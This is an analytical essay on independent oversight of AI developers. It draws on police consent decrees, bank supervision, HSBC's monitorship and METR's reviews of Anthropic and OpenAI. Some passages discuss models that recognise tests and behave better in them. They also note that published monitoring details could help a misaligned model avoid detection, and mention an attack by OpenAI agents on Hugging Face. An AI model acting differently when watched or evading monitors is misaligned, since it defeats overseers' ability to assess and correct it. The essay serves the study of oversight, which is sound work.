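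OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods could close the gap in AEF-1 if they covered people arriving from a developer as well as people leaving for one. But the company under assessment is a poor choice to enforce them. OpenAI can already reject Transluce's staff over conflicts of interest, and a developer with that power could reject a harsh critic as conflicted while approving a sympathetic former colleague. It would be safer for evaluators to write the rules into their own employment contracts and for an outsider to check them.

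The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter about business ties. It says developers should not own or govern their embedded evaluators, make payment depend on the findings, or do other significant business with them. Accenture seems to fail the last condition because it uses Claude Code heavily. The letter also asks each developer to embed several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree. This remedy has the best record elsewhere, but it will work less well if the evaluators all come from the same small community.

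None of these rules addresses an overseer's hope of being invited back. Transluce will write its first report while OpenAI can still decide how much access Transluce gets for the follow-up planned for 2027. A contract that fixed the later access in advance would remove most of the pressure this creates.

People whom AI systems might harm have no formal role in any of these arrangements. The closest thing to one may be Anthropic's early discussions with Hugging Face about having it serve as an evaluator. The attack by OpenAI's agents gives Hugging Face a reason to ask hard questions about containment. It also hosts models that compete with Anthropic's, which makes it less likely to be captured but gives it a business interest of its own.

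## The standards an overseer checks against

Even an independent overseer has to decide what counts as a failure. If nobody has settled that beforehand, a finding is just the overseer's opinion, and the institution can always reply that the overseer expected too much. Consent decrees address this by turning a complaint about policing into a long list of requirements that a monitor can check one at a time, whereas AI developers mostly write their own requirements.

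### How a monitor marks a police department

Albuquerque, New Mexico, signed a settlement with the Justice Department in 2014, after federal investigators found that its police had a pattern of using excessive force, particularly against people with mental illness. The agreement has 276 numbered paragraphs in ten sections, and an independent monitor, James Ginger, reported regularly on how well the city was complying with them.

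A monitor needs a way to test each requirement before marking it. For a rule that officers must try warnings and persuasion, where possible, before using force, the monitor has to decide which records would show compliance, how many to read, and how to mark a case in which the officer had no time to warn anyone. Monitors normally write down a method for each requirement and let the city and the Justice Department comment before the review starts, which makes it harder for either side to attack the method just because it dislikes the result. The monitor's team then marks a sample of files and passes the requirement if enough of them comply, usually 95%.

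Ginger graded compliance at three levels. According to KOB's *APD meets DOJ reform requirements, marking historic milestone*, primary compliance means the new policies are in place, secondary compliance means the matching training is in place, and operational compliance means officers use the policies.

| Monitor's report | Primary (policy) | Secondary (training) | Operational (practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
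| 14th, November 2021 | 100% | 82% | 62% |
| 15th, 2022 | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| 18th, November 2023 | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| 19th, 2024 | 100% | 100% | 96% |

A city can reach primary compliance long before it reaches operational compliance. When the department first reached 100% primary compliance, Ginger explained in The Durango Herald's *Albuquerque police complying with oversight policies* that this meant it had written and issued the policies the settlement called for. Putting them into practice took years longer. Much of the later improvement came from better investigations of officers' use of force. An outside team guided those investigations after the Justice Department threatened to seek a contempt ruling. The operational grade for 2023 therefore partly reflects work the department did with help, and only a later check could show whether it kept meeting the standard alone.

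Even the operational grade can hide a serious failure. The Albuquerque Journal reported that the monitor's 18th report, which found the highest compliance so far, also described "a grave and substantial malfeasance" by the department's leaders, who had wrongly ruled a fatal police shooting justified. It was the second such case in a year. The grade can be high despite such a failure because it is a kind of average. If a monitor reads 100 force files and the only bad one concerns a death, the department scores 99% on that requirement.

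The headline figure also gives every paragraph the same weight. City Desk ABQ reported that Albuquerque stood at 96% in the 19th report because ten paragraphs, all about the city's civilian oversight agency, were still out of compliance. Those ten are 3.6% of the 276 paragraphs, which accounts for the whole shortfall. The city therefore cleared the 95% mark while its permanent overseer was barely working. The agency didn't have the staff to investigate complaints efficiently, and its board had just started meeting again after a year's break.

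None of the three grades measures harm. In 2022, the eighth year of the settlement, Albuquerque's police killed people at a higher rate than police in almost any other large American city. This doesn't show that the reforms failed, because killings also depend on things the police don't control, and one city has too few of them to give a reliable trend. For the same reasons, it makes sense for a decree to grade conduct. But the people who asked for the decree wanted fewer deaths, and a monitor who reports only grades can't tell them whether deaths have fallen.

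### How much a sample can show

Suppose a decree requires 95% of traffic stops to follow the rules, and the monitor finds that 97 of 100 sampled stops did. The department could easily still be below the standard, because a different 100 stops would probably have given a slightly different count. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 91.5% to 99%. For the bottom of the range to reach 95%, the monitor would need to sample about 460 stops and find the same 97% complying.

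The table shows how often departments with different true rates would pass a test that requires at least 95 good stops out of 100.

| True compliance rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 93% | 29% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 97% | 92% |

A department that exactly meets the standard will fail nearly four times in ten, and one that falls two points short will pass nearly three times in ten. The more requirements a decree has, the more likely a department is to fail at least one by chance. If a department truly complies 97% of the time with each of 50 requirements, and the monitor draws a separate sample of 100 files for each one, the department will pass all 50 in the same review less than 2% of the time. Sampling error may be a small part of the reason Oakland's police met all 51 of their requirements at the same time for only a few months in 23 years, although they also had much bigger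 problems.

A monitor who requires the whole confidence interval to be at least 95% protects residents from a false pass, but keeps some compliant departments under oversight for years longer at the city's expense. Accepting the observed figure splits the risk of error more evenly between residents and the city. Neither approach accounts for stops that officers never recorded, because the monitor samples from the records.

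### Three hundred clean tests

The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models, though the failure being tested for is usually much rarer. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 tests of whether a model will help with an attack, and the model never does. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 300 clean results would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests approximates this limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

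A failure rate below 1 per cent is weak assurance for a product that millions of people use. That limit would allow nearly 10,000 failures in a million tasks. An evaluator would need three million tests without a failure to show a rate below one in a million.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the model's real work, which they rarely are. Evaluators invent scenarios and tend to reuse a good one with small changes. If the 300 tests are 10 scenarios with 30 variations each, and the model responds to all variations of a scenario in much the same way, the evaluator learns about as much as from 10 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 26%.

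Recent models often recognise that they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. This can make a model look much safer than it is. If a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 95% of tests, each test has only a 1 in 400 chance of exposing the problem. An evaluator who runs 300 tests then has a 47% chance of seeing no failures and reporting a failure rate below 1%, when the real rate is 5%.

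Ginger's team avoided much of this difficulty by reading files on past incidents instead of staging new ones. An overseer of an AI developer can do something similar by sampling the records of real tasks, much as METR read thousands of logs after the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluator then doesn't have to guess how closely the tests resemble real use. But this method can't assess a model that nobody has used yet, and a model may behave well in a real task because it mistakes the task for a test.

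### Safety frameworks

An AI developer's closest equivalent to Albuquerque's 276 paragraphs is its safety framework, which some laws now require large developers to publish. Unlike Albuquerque, the developer writes the framework and can change it on its own.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 51%.

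| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining every company's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis (measuring risks and setting limits) | 17% | 28% |

The low scores seem to have two causes. Governance requires appointing a risk officer, using internal auditors and specifying who makes the final decision, which other industries learned to do long ago. The companies could do this now, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. On risk analysis, even the companies' best practices combined score only 28%, which suggests that nobody in the industry knows how to do it well.

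The wording of AI companies' commitments is often too loose for an overseer to check. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. Several companies judged risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowered its standards, the others could do the same without breaking a commitment.

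A developer has a motive to keep the wording of its framework loose. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to take appropriate steps is much harder to break than a promise to stop training at a specific test score.

The percentages should be read with caution. Stelling and colleagues all worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, and they measured the frameworks against an ideal that SaferAI researchers had helped to write. They checked whether each commitment was present but did not assess its quality, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. The frameworks have also changed since the study. More importantly, the study covers only what Ginger would have called primary compliance. Albuquerque had all its policies in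 place when it was following 62% of its requirements, and a company with a thin framework might still be careful in practice.

### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company fears that as Claude does more of this research, people may lose track of how the next models are made. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second has three conditions: Anthropic observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year, automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

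How fast progress appears depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic uses two: the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Suppose, hypothetically, that a measure of ability now rises 21 points a year, and that the two baselines are 10 and 12 points a year. Progress is then 2.1 times the first baseline but only 1.75 times the second.

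The policy also warns that doubling progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would have to work roughly ten times as fast to double progress. Some progress comes from better methods and some from more computing power, so doubling the total pace requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter about equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which brings the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. An overseer who mistook that figure for the pace of progress would think the company had passed the threshold long ago.

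The evidence METR found inadequate in Anthropic's February 2026 report was mainly a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. By August, Anthropic had revised the threshold and was citing measurements of progress. It did at least list the revision in its August report. Stelling and colleagues point out that when a company doesn't explain such changes, outsiders can't easily tell an improvement from a weakened commitment.

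The public and private versions of the August report gave different impressions of how near the company was to a doubling. Brinsa adds that Anthropic thought its private estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low. In its review, published on 5 November, METR concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Yet Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

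Those two statements are consistent, since someone who puts the chance at 35% can call something both plausible and unlikely. The gap between METR's figure of 1.97 and a full doubling is tiny compared with the uncertainty in such a measurement. The two organisations mostly differed over how to describe a number just below the threshold. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right.

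METR published a second assessment on the same day, covering progress up to October, though Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report, compared its public findings with Anthropic's policy. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The researchers who leaned the other way were judging the situation in July, so the two views don't contradict each other.

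Anthropic settled the matter five days later in a filing for its planned sale of shares to the public. In its first filing, on 26 October, the company had warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had already occurred, and said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic put its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, with some uncertainty, in documentation dated 9 November. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

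Anthropic was right to count expected progress, because measurements lag behind research and a company that waited for proof would take precautions too late. The decision also counts in its favour because declaring the threshold met brings the company more scrutiny. But a forecast is much harder for an outsider to test than the acceleration already visible in Anthropic's data, which METR could examine. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't give the size or timing of the expected speed-up or name the models that would cause it.

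The declaration appeared in a share offering, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that sells shares can be sued for leaving out a risk it knows about, which may be why Anthropic made the statement so plainly, though it hasn't said so. METR's review may also have helped, but METR could only publish its opinion. Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it and then decided that it had been met, whereas in Albuquerque the monitor gave the grades and a judge decided what followed from them.

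### The case for a standards board

A permanent outside body could take over that job from the companies. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a board that would develop methods for auditing AI and keep them up to date. It would resemble the bodies that set accounting standards, or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes safety standards for nuclear power.

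They want the board to do more than write a rulebook. They think a fixed standard for AI is harmful, because it goes out of date quickly but still gives the impression that somebody has checked. In less than a year, ChatGPT changed its underlying model and then gained the ability to handle images, so an audit designed for the original would soon have missed most of what mattered. People also find new uses for existing models. In early 2023 programmers built AutoGPT, which strung together many calls to a language model to pursue a plan in several steps, and no earlier audit had tested for that. A model can even become more dangerous without changing, if other tools improve. For example, one that can write code but poses no biological threat today might pose one once biological design software gets better.

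For these reasons, Manheim and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company builds a model as well as the finished product. They suggest that developers write down, before training, what they expect a model to be able to do, and that auditors compare this with the result. This would be a useful check when a company can meet a threshold based on its own expectations. If Anthropic had given METR its forecasts before each training run, METR could have built up a record of how accurate they were.

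The usual objection is that AI evaluation is too immature for standards and writing them now would freeze bad methods in place. Manheim and colleagues would answer that a board exists to keep changing them, but experience in accounting suggests that this is hard. When the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, began work in 2003, it adopted the profession's existing standards as a temporary measure, and many were still in force twenty years later. Once laws and contracts refer to a standard and firms have trained their staff to meet it, revising it is slow and always meets objections. Manheim and colleagues themselves mention capture as a danger in setting standards, and the large developers would have the most experts to send to a board's meetings.

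The objection is strong against fixing the content of tests, because nobody yet knows the best test for deception and a mandatory one would soon be useless, especially if models learned to recognise it. It is much weaker against fixing what an evaluator must report, such as the exact model version, the number of independent scenarios, and how often the model showed signs of recognising the test. A board could also require every threshold to have a stated measure, baseline and degree of certainty that triggers it. Under such a rule, Anthropic and METR would have known in July whether a factor of 1.97 was enough.

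## What overseers may publish

METR and Anthropic could disagree in public about a speed-up of 1.97 because METR was free to publish the figure, but most of the strongest evidence METR saw that autumn stayed private. A law, a court or a contract, rather than the overseer, usually determines whether findings reach the public, a few officials, or only the institution examined.

### What publication does

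Publication lets other people check the overseer. Albuquerque's monitor filed his reports publicly, so local journalists could see which requirements the city was still failing despite the headline grade of 96%.

Publication also gives findings to people who could act on them but have no right to demand them, such as voters and investors. It makes inaction visible too, whereas a police chief can ignore a private recommendation with few consequences.

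There is good evidence that publicity improves compliance in at least one field, workplace safety. From 2009, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, generally issued a press release when an employer's penalty passed a cut-off of about $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson compared workplaces near employers just above the cut-off with workplaces near employers just below it. Those near a publicised employer went on to comply much better. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement as from one press release. The effect may be weaker for AI developers, since there are only a few of them and a missing guard rail is easier to understand than a gap in the monitoring of AI agents.

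Overseers also handle material that could do harm if published. Police files name victims, as well as officers whom investigators cleared. Company records contain trade secrets, and a report on a security weakness can help attackers find it. Staff may speak less freely if their remarks might be published.

An overseer can usually leave out a victim's name without weakening the finding, and can describe a security weakness once the company has fixed it. Witnesses' candour is harder to protect, because they decide how much to say before they know what the report will contain.

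### Police monitors and bank examiners

Police monitors work largely in public. A consent decree normally requires them to file regular reports with the court. The city and the Justice Department usually see a draft and can comment, but they can't stop the report. Albuquerque's residents learned from such a report that the monitor had accused their police leaders of malfeasance in a year of record compliance.

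Bank examiners keep their reports and ratings confidential, and a bank may not even publish its own rating. Supervisors fear that depositors who learned of an examiner's doubts would all withdraw their money at once, which could destroy a bank that still had time to recover.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, problems its supervisors had told it to fix, about three times as many as similar banks. The public found out only when the Federal Reserve published a review the following month. Releasing the findings early in 2023 might have started the bank run sooner. But if the public had seen the first findings in 2021, when the bank looked healthy, its managers would have had a stronger reason to fix them.

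Regulators can publish bad news about banks without causing a run. In May 2009 US regulators published stress tests of the 19 largest banks and announced that ten of them together needed about $75 billion more capital. The banks raised most of it from private investors. The government had promised to supply whatever they couldn't raise, so depositors learned of the problem and the remedy at the same time.

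Secrecy also does less harm in banking than it would elsewhere, because examiners don't depend on public pressure. The agency that receives their findings can order a bank to change, and it publishes its formal orders. An overseer without that power depends on public pressure, so it needs other people to read its report.

### The fight over HSBC's report

Corporate monitors usually report in private to the company and the prosecutors. HSBC's monitor, Michael Cherkasky, checked the bank's controls against money laundering. John Gleeson, the federal judge who approved the bank's 2012 settlement, insisted on supervising how it was carried out and had the prosecutors file one of Cherkasky's reports with the court under seal. The prosecutors had already published a summary indicating that Cherkasky thought some of the bank's reforms were too slow.

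In 2015 Hubert Dean Moore, a customer with a complaint about his HSBC mortgage, wrote to the court asking to see the report. Gleeson ruled in January 2016 that the public had a right to a redacted version. HSBC and the Justice Department appealed, arguing that bank employees would be less open with the monitor if the report were made public, and that criminals could use it to find weak points.

The appeals court overturned Gleeson's decision in July 2017, but mostly for a different reason. The public has a right of access to "judicial documents", which help a court do its job. The court held that Gleeson had no general power to supervise the settlement, because prosecutors had agreed to postpone the charges and it was for prosecutors to decide whether to pursue them. The report was therefore not a judicial document, and it stayed sealed. Judge Rosemary Pooler agreed with the result but was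 troubled that the law left prosecutors with so little oversight.

This explains why a police monitor's report is public and a corporate monitor's often isn't, even when the two do much the same work. A judge uses the police monitor's findings to decide whether a decree should end. In HSBC's case, the prosecutors decided the outcome themselves and let the charges lapse in December 2017.

Leaked bank filings that journalists published in 2020 showed that HSBC moved millions of dollars for a Ponzi scheme in 2013 and 2014, after learning of the suspected fraud. HSBC said it had always met its legal duty to report such activity. Outsiders can't tell whether Cherkasky's team noticed the case, or whether the prosecutors had good grounds for their confidence in the bank.

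A journalist also sued for the report under freedom of information law. In 2024 a different appeals court sent that case back to a lower court, which had not properly considered whether releasing each part of the report would do harm. Considering each part is much better than asking whether the whole document is secret, because even a sensitive report may contain conclusions that could be published without harm.

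### New York's police records

A 1976 New York state law, section 50-a, made police officers' personnel records confidential unless the officer agreed or a judge ordered their release. Its supporters wanted to stop defence lawyers from using irrelevant complaints to embarrass officers in court, but officials came to read it much more broadly. After decades of showing reporters summaries of disciplinary decisions, the New York City police stopped in 2016 because they had concluded that the law forbade it.

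The legislature repealed section 50-a in June 2020, weeks after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd. *ProPublica* soon published the complaint histories of about 4,000 serving New York City officers, each with at least one proven allegation. The New York Civil Liberties Union published 323,911 complaint records going back to 1985. By its count, fewer than 3% had led to a penalty.

The *New York Times* also found from the records that over two decades the police department had reduced or rejected the city complaint board's recommendation in about 71% of some 6,900 charges for which the board had sought the most severe discipline. Some of those decisions may have been right, since the board can make mistakes. But for most of that time New Yorkers couldn't debate individual cases because they couldn't see them. The repeal made ignoring the board more embarrassing, though it gave the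 board no new powers.

Publication also hurt some people who had done nothing wrong. The NYCLU's records included complaints that investigators had found to be false or could not settle, while *ProPublica* left out allegations that investigators had judged unfounded. In 2025 New York's highest court ruled that police departments can't withhold unproven complaints as a class, though they can still protect privacy in individual records.

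### Vetoes, redactions and delays

AI evaluators mostly depend on contracts for the right to publish, and four terms matter most. Three of them let the developer block a report (a veto), remove information from it (a redaction right), or hold it back for a time (a delay). The fourth lets the evaluator tell readers that the developer has used one of the other three.

Suppose evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 30. Developers let all 70 clean reports appear but veto 20 of the other 30. Readers see 80 reports, 10 of which describe a serious problem, and conclude that the rate is 12.5% when it is 30%. If the evaluators are allowed to disclose the vetoes, readers can learn that 20 reports are missing and that the true rate is between 10% and 30%.

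Suspicious readers will assume the worst about the missing reports. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that this suspicion can force companies to disclose, because a company with only mildly bad news does better to reveal it than to let people imagine something terrible. The argument is weaker for AI, since a developer that has done nothing wrong may also withhold information to protect a legitimate secret.

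A short delay before publication can be reasonable, but a delay without an end date amounts to a veto. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

METR's agreements have combined these terms in several ways. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI reviewed the text before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the cuts, which were details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato wrote that the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and thought the review reasonable for work that METR had not intended as formal oversight. The arrangement lasted at least until June 2026, when METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

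METR got better terms for a joint study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), no company had the right to approve the public report, though each saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy.

A company could leave METR's study without public disclosure until it had approved the use of its private information. Four companies finished, and readers can't know whether a fifth dropped out. Companies could also remove or anonymise their private information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the loss highly relevant to its conclusions.

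METR was unusually frank about its restraint. It said that it relies on good working relationships with the companies and that this affected which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Contract terms would not reveal this kind of restraint, so readers know about it only because METR disclosed it.

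| METR assessment | Could a company stop it? | Could a company remove information? | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company study, early 2026 | No, but it could leave silently | Yes | Noted removals only if highly relevant |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes, the post needed approval | Yes, as a condition of approval | That OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Anthropic's misalignment report, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | Anthropic used neither right |
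| Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | No | Yes, any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

### The October review

The October review shows that an evaluator can write a harsh report even when the company under review controls what is published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

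METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This was a better outcome than the contract guaranteed. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing publication, though a veto would have been awkward to explain if it had become public. The next evaluator working under a veto can't count on the same treatment.

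An unredacted review can still depend on evidence that readers never see. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of its report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Evaluators can check whether redactions are fair if they see the report with and without them. METR (2025) compared both versions of the drafts of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, published in 2025, and judged the redactions justified on balance. This check doesn't work for evidence that was never in the report. In the section on automated research in its February 2026 report, Anthropic only summarised its internal tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and its staff survey. METR's review of that section had no specific redactions to comment on, and METR did not review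 whether Anthropic was right to leave the details out.

### The November assessment

For the November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was moving, METR had much better access but could publish far less of what it learned. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews in eleven weeks.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the evidence that remained. The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its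 models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which on a simple reading means that progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

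A sceptical reader could conclude from the range of 1.1 to 2.9 that very little had changed. METR's confidence came largely from other evidence, and METR said Anthropic had removed a majority of what METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers.

METR was allowed to say all this, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can learn from the table and the notes in the text what kinds of evidence are missing and which conclusions depend on them, but not what the missing evidence showed. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted.

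The most troubling gap, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is the missing analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop the research from accelerating further. METR reported no clear bottleneck, but outsiders cannot check this. Mowshowitz reads the redactions as a hint that the private case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

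The table has a practical use as well, because a list of withheld items gives investigators something to name in a subpoena.

### The terms at OpenAI

The four organisations in OpenAI's November pilots may publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. This is a clear improvement on the June arrangement, under which METR needed approval to publish. The size of the improvement will depend on how broadly OpenAI defines "confidential" and how long the delays last.

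Transluce plans to list the requests that OpenAI refused, which will help readers judge how much its pilot covered. Apollo Research has similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency", meaning openness about an assessment even where some of its contents must stay secret. Such rights keep readers from mistaking a narrow assessment for a thorough one, but they can't replace the missing findings.

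### Evidence or verdicts

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, since nobody yet has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Accountants can certify a company's books because their profession broadly agrees on a standard. AI safety has few such standards, so Cotra wants evaluators to work more like scientists, who test hypotheses and show their data.

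Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies would learn which safety methods work elsewhere, in enough detail to copy them. Competitors find it socially and legally hard to share such details in private. Outside scientists could join the debate, and although a catastrophe would harm them too, they gain less from moving fast than the companies' employees do. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with choosing a friendly one.

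The third benefit addresses much of the worry about METR's social ties, because readers who can follow the evidence don't need to know about those ties. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out its prompts and code, yet Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the attack about as well as she can.

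Detailed evidence can help the wrong people, depending on what it is about. Details of how one company trains models to behave safely could make its rivals safer, while details of how AI speeds up research could help them move faster, which is a bad outcome for anyone worried about the pace of AI development. Anthropic's reason for its November redactions is therefore stronger than it would be for hiding how it monitors its agents. Publishing a full description of that monitoring carries a different risk, because attackers, or a misaligned model that had read it, could use it to avoid detection.

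A redaction that protects commercial secrets can also hide information that is inconvenient for the company. Some redactions could expire. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year, and it publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. It published criticisms of Deloitte this way in 2011. Anthropic could agree to release its research data after a year or two, once rivals had little to gain from it. That would be too late to affect decisions about the current models, but it would show whether METR had judged the evidence well.

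On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science, requested the full METR report on the committee's behalf. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

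Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for the report in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case against publishing the secrets, but said this did not prevent Anthropic from showing them to a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI.

Byrne has the better argument. The danger of competitors reading the material is a reason to keep it from competitors, not from a committee of MPs. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, since politicians don't work under the security rules that METR accepts. To avoid this, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, could read the full report and advise the committee. The MPs would then have a second opinion on METR's judgment, though rival companies and outside scientists would still have only the public version.

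## What happens after a finding

Even if Byrne's committee gets to read the whole METR report, it can't order Anthropic to change anything. Many other overseers also can't order changes after they report. The table lists six things that can follow a finding, from weakest to strongest.

| Consequence | What the institution has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | Most civilian review boards |
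| Duty to reply | Answer in public, though it may refuse | Meta, on policy advice from its Oversight Board |
| Duty to comply or explain | Follow the advice or give written reasons | New York's police commissioner |
| Fine | Pay | AI developers under the EU's AI Act |
| Contempt of court | Obey the judge, who can impose penalties until it does | New York City, over its jails, in 2024 |
| Replacement of management | Give up control to an outsider | New York City, over its jails, in 2026 |

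In their 1992 book proposing tripartism, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and move to harsher measures only when it fails. They thought persuasion works best when a company knows that harsher measures are available. This is plausible, but the company also has to believe that the regulator will use them.

### New York's police commissioner

New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board investigates complaints against the city's police and recommends discipline. The police commissioner makes the final decision and must explain in writing any departure from the board's recommendation.

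The New York City Comptroller's *Audit on the Timeliness of Civilian Complaint Review Board’s Investigations* covers 1,929 cases from January 2024 to May 2025 in which the board found misconduct but, instead of seeking formal charges, recommended penalties such as training or the loss of up to ten days' leave or pay. The police department imposed the recommended discipline, or something harsher, in 46.1% of these cases.

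The police rarely disagreed with the board. The department reviewed the evidence and chose a lighter penalty than the board recommended, or none, in only 47 cases. It closed another 993 cases, or 51.5%, without reviewing them, on the grounds that they had arrived too close to the 18-month legal deadline for starting discipline.

| Commissioner | Cases | Closed without review | Agreed with the board, all cases | Agreed with the board, reviewed cases |
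|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Caban, until September 2024 | 721 | 538 | 22.9% | 90% |
| Thomas Donlon (acting), until November 2024 | 302 | 283 | 6.3% | 100% |
| Jessica Tisch, since November 2024 | 906 | 172 | 77.8% | 96% |

The three commissioners differ greatly in the fourth column but little in the last. The last column may make them look better than they were, because the unreviewed cases could have included the contentious ones. The board and the department have also used the same penalty guidelines since 2021, so they ought to agree fairly often.

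The board was partly to blame for the late cases. It took 476 days on average to finish a case in which it found misconduct, which left the police department about ten weeks. Finished investigations waited an average of five months for board members to vote on them, partly because officials had left seats on the board empty. But from February 2023 the department generally refused any case with less than 60 days left. Of the 538 cases it closed this way under Caban, 510 still had more than 30 working days left, and those six weeks should have been enough to read at least some of them.

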